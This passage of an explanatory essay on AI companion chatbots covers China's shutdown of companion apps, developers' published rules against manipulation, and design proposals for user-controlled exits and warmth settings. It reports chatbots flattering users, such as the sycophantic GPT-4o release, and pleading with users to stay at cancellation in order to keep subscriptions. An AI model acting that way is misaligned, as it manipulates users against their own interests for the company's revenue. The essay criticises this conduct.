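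It is harder to say whether the companies wronged these users by shutting the companions down. Chen called her use an addiction that made her cling to the past, but she also said she would gladly pay to have the companion back. Supporters of the rules can cite her as an example of dependence, and opponents can cite her as an adult who knows what she wants. We can't judge how millions of other users fared from a few interviews with people upset enough to talk to reporters. Some of the others may have been relieved or hardly noticed.

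The way the companies did it is much easier to criticise. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan who studies AI companionship, argues that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. The Measures partly provide for this by requiring advance notice of a shutdown where possible and letting users copy their conversations. Taking away a lonely person's chatbot does not make her less lonely, whatever the government's reasons, and Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, urges policymakers to support the people who turn to chatbots for comfort.

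### What developers promise

Companies that make the underlying models have also written their own rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, the models should not flatter users or steer them by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. A model should not treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. If someone regards a model as a companion, it should support that person's ties to other people.

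Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, argument, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion. Claude should not try to increase engagement or encourage reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses can give Claude another name and personality, but they may not turn it against its users' basic interests.

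Either document would rule out the lonely message on a cancellation page. The idea of reliance that a person endorses on reflection also resembles Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy and shares its weakness, because a year of agreeable conversation may have shaped the reflection.

Outsiders can check some of this, for example by saying goodbye to a chatbot two hundred times and counting the replies that plead with them to stay. They can't see which replies the company rewarded in training, which version it kept because fewer people cancelled, or what a business customer wrote in its system prompt. Dependence is harder still to check, because it takes months to develop and only the company has the conversations. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations was unusually open, but the company chose the questions and used its own models to do the rating.

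A company's written rules guarantee little about how its chatbot will behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o without testing for sycophancy. Users have more reason to trust a promise if the company names a test that would show the promise had been broken and publishes the results. California's new law requires independent audits of how companies protect children, according to Levy. In the June draft, however, the audit reports went to the attorney general in confidence, and researchers could see them only under an agreement, so parents choosing a chatbot would learn little from them.

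### Designs that leave the choice to the user

A company can do a good deal for users' freedom without taking away their companions. The simplest change is a neutral exit, where the chatbot says goodnight when Mara does and gives her the link when she asks to cancel. This is possible, since Flourish, the wellbeing app in the farewell audit, never pleaded with users to stay. If Mara has chosen a dramatic character, it can still get upset within the story, as long as the exit always works and the character doesn't speak on the payment page.

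Letting users choose between a brisk chatbot and a tender one respects the fact that they want different things, but a warmth setting may not work as they expect. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, so someone who turns the setting down from high to medium to protect herself might end up more attached. Warmth training also made models less accurate. A good control would therefore adjust tone separately from agreement, so that a user could have a gentle chatbot that still tells her she is wrong. Nobody has yet shown that developers can fully separate the two, and until someone does, the company should tell users about the trade-off.

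The company could state its commercial aim when it makes an offer, as an honest shop would: "We'd like to keep you as a customer, so here is an offer." Judging by the shopping experiment, this may not make the offer less persuasive, but it makes clear that the company wants something from the user. Repeating it in every message would only teach people to skip it.

The chatbot should also not claim to need the user. It can be warm about her ("I hope the interview goes well") without asking her to look after it. Some adults will want a companion that says it misses them, and they should be able to have one. A company can offer this as a setting that is off by default, and suspend it whenever the user is deciding about money, leaving the chatbot or another person in her life. She would then get the fiction she asked for without the company using it to persuade her to renew her subscription.

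Jonas may have switched the chatbot's affection on and be unable to bring himself to switch it off, so he needs a further safeguard. The chatbot could ask him on an ordinary day how he wants it to behave when he is at his worst, and keep to his answer when that happens.
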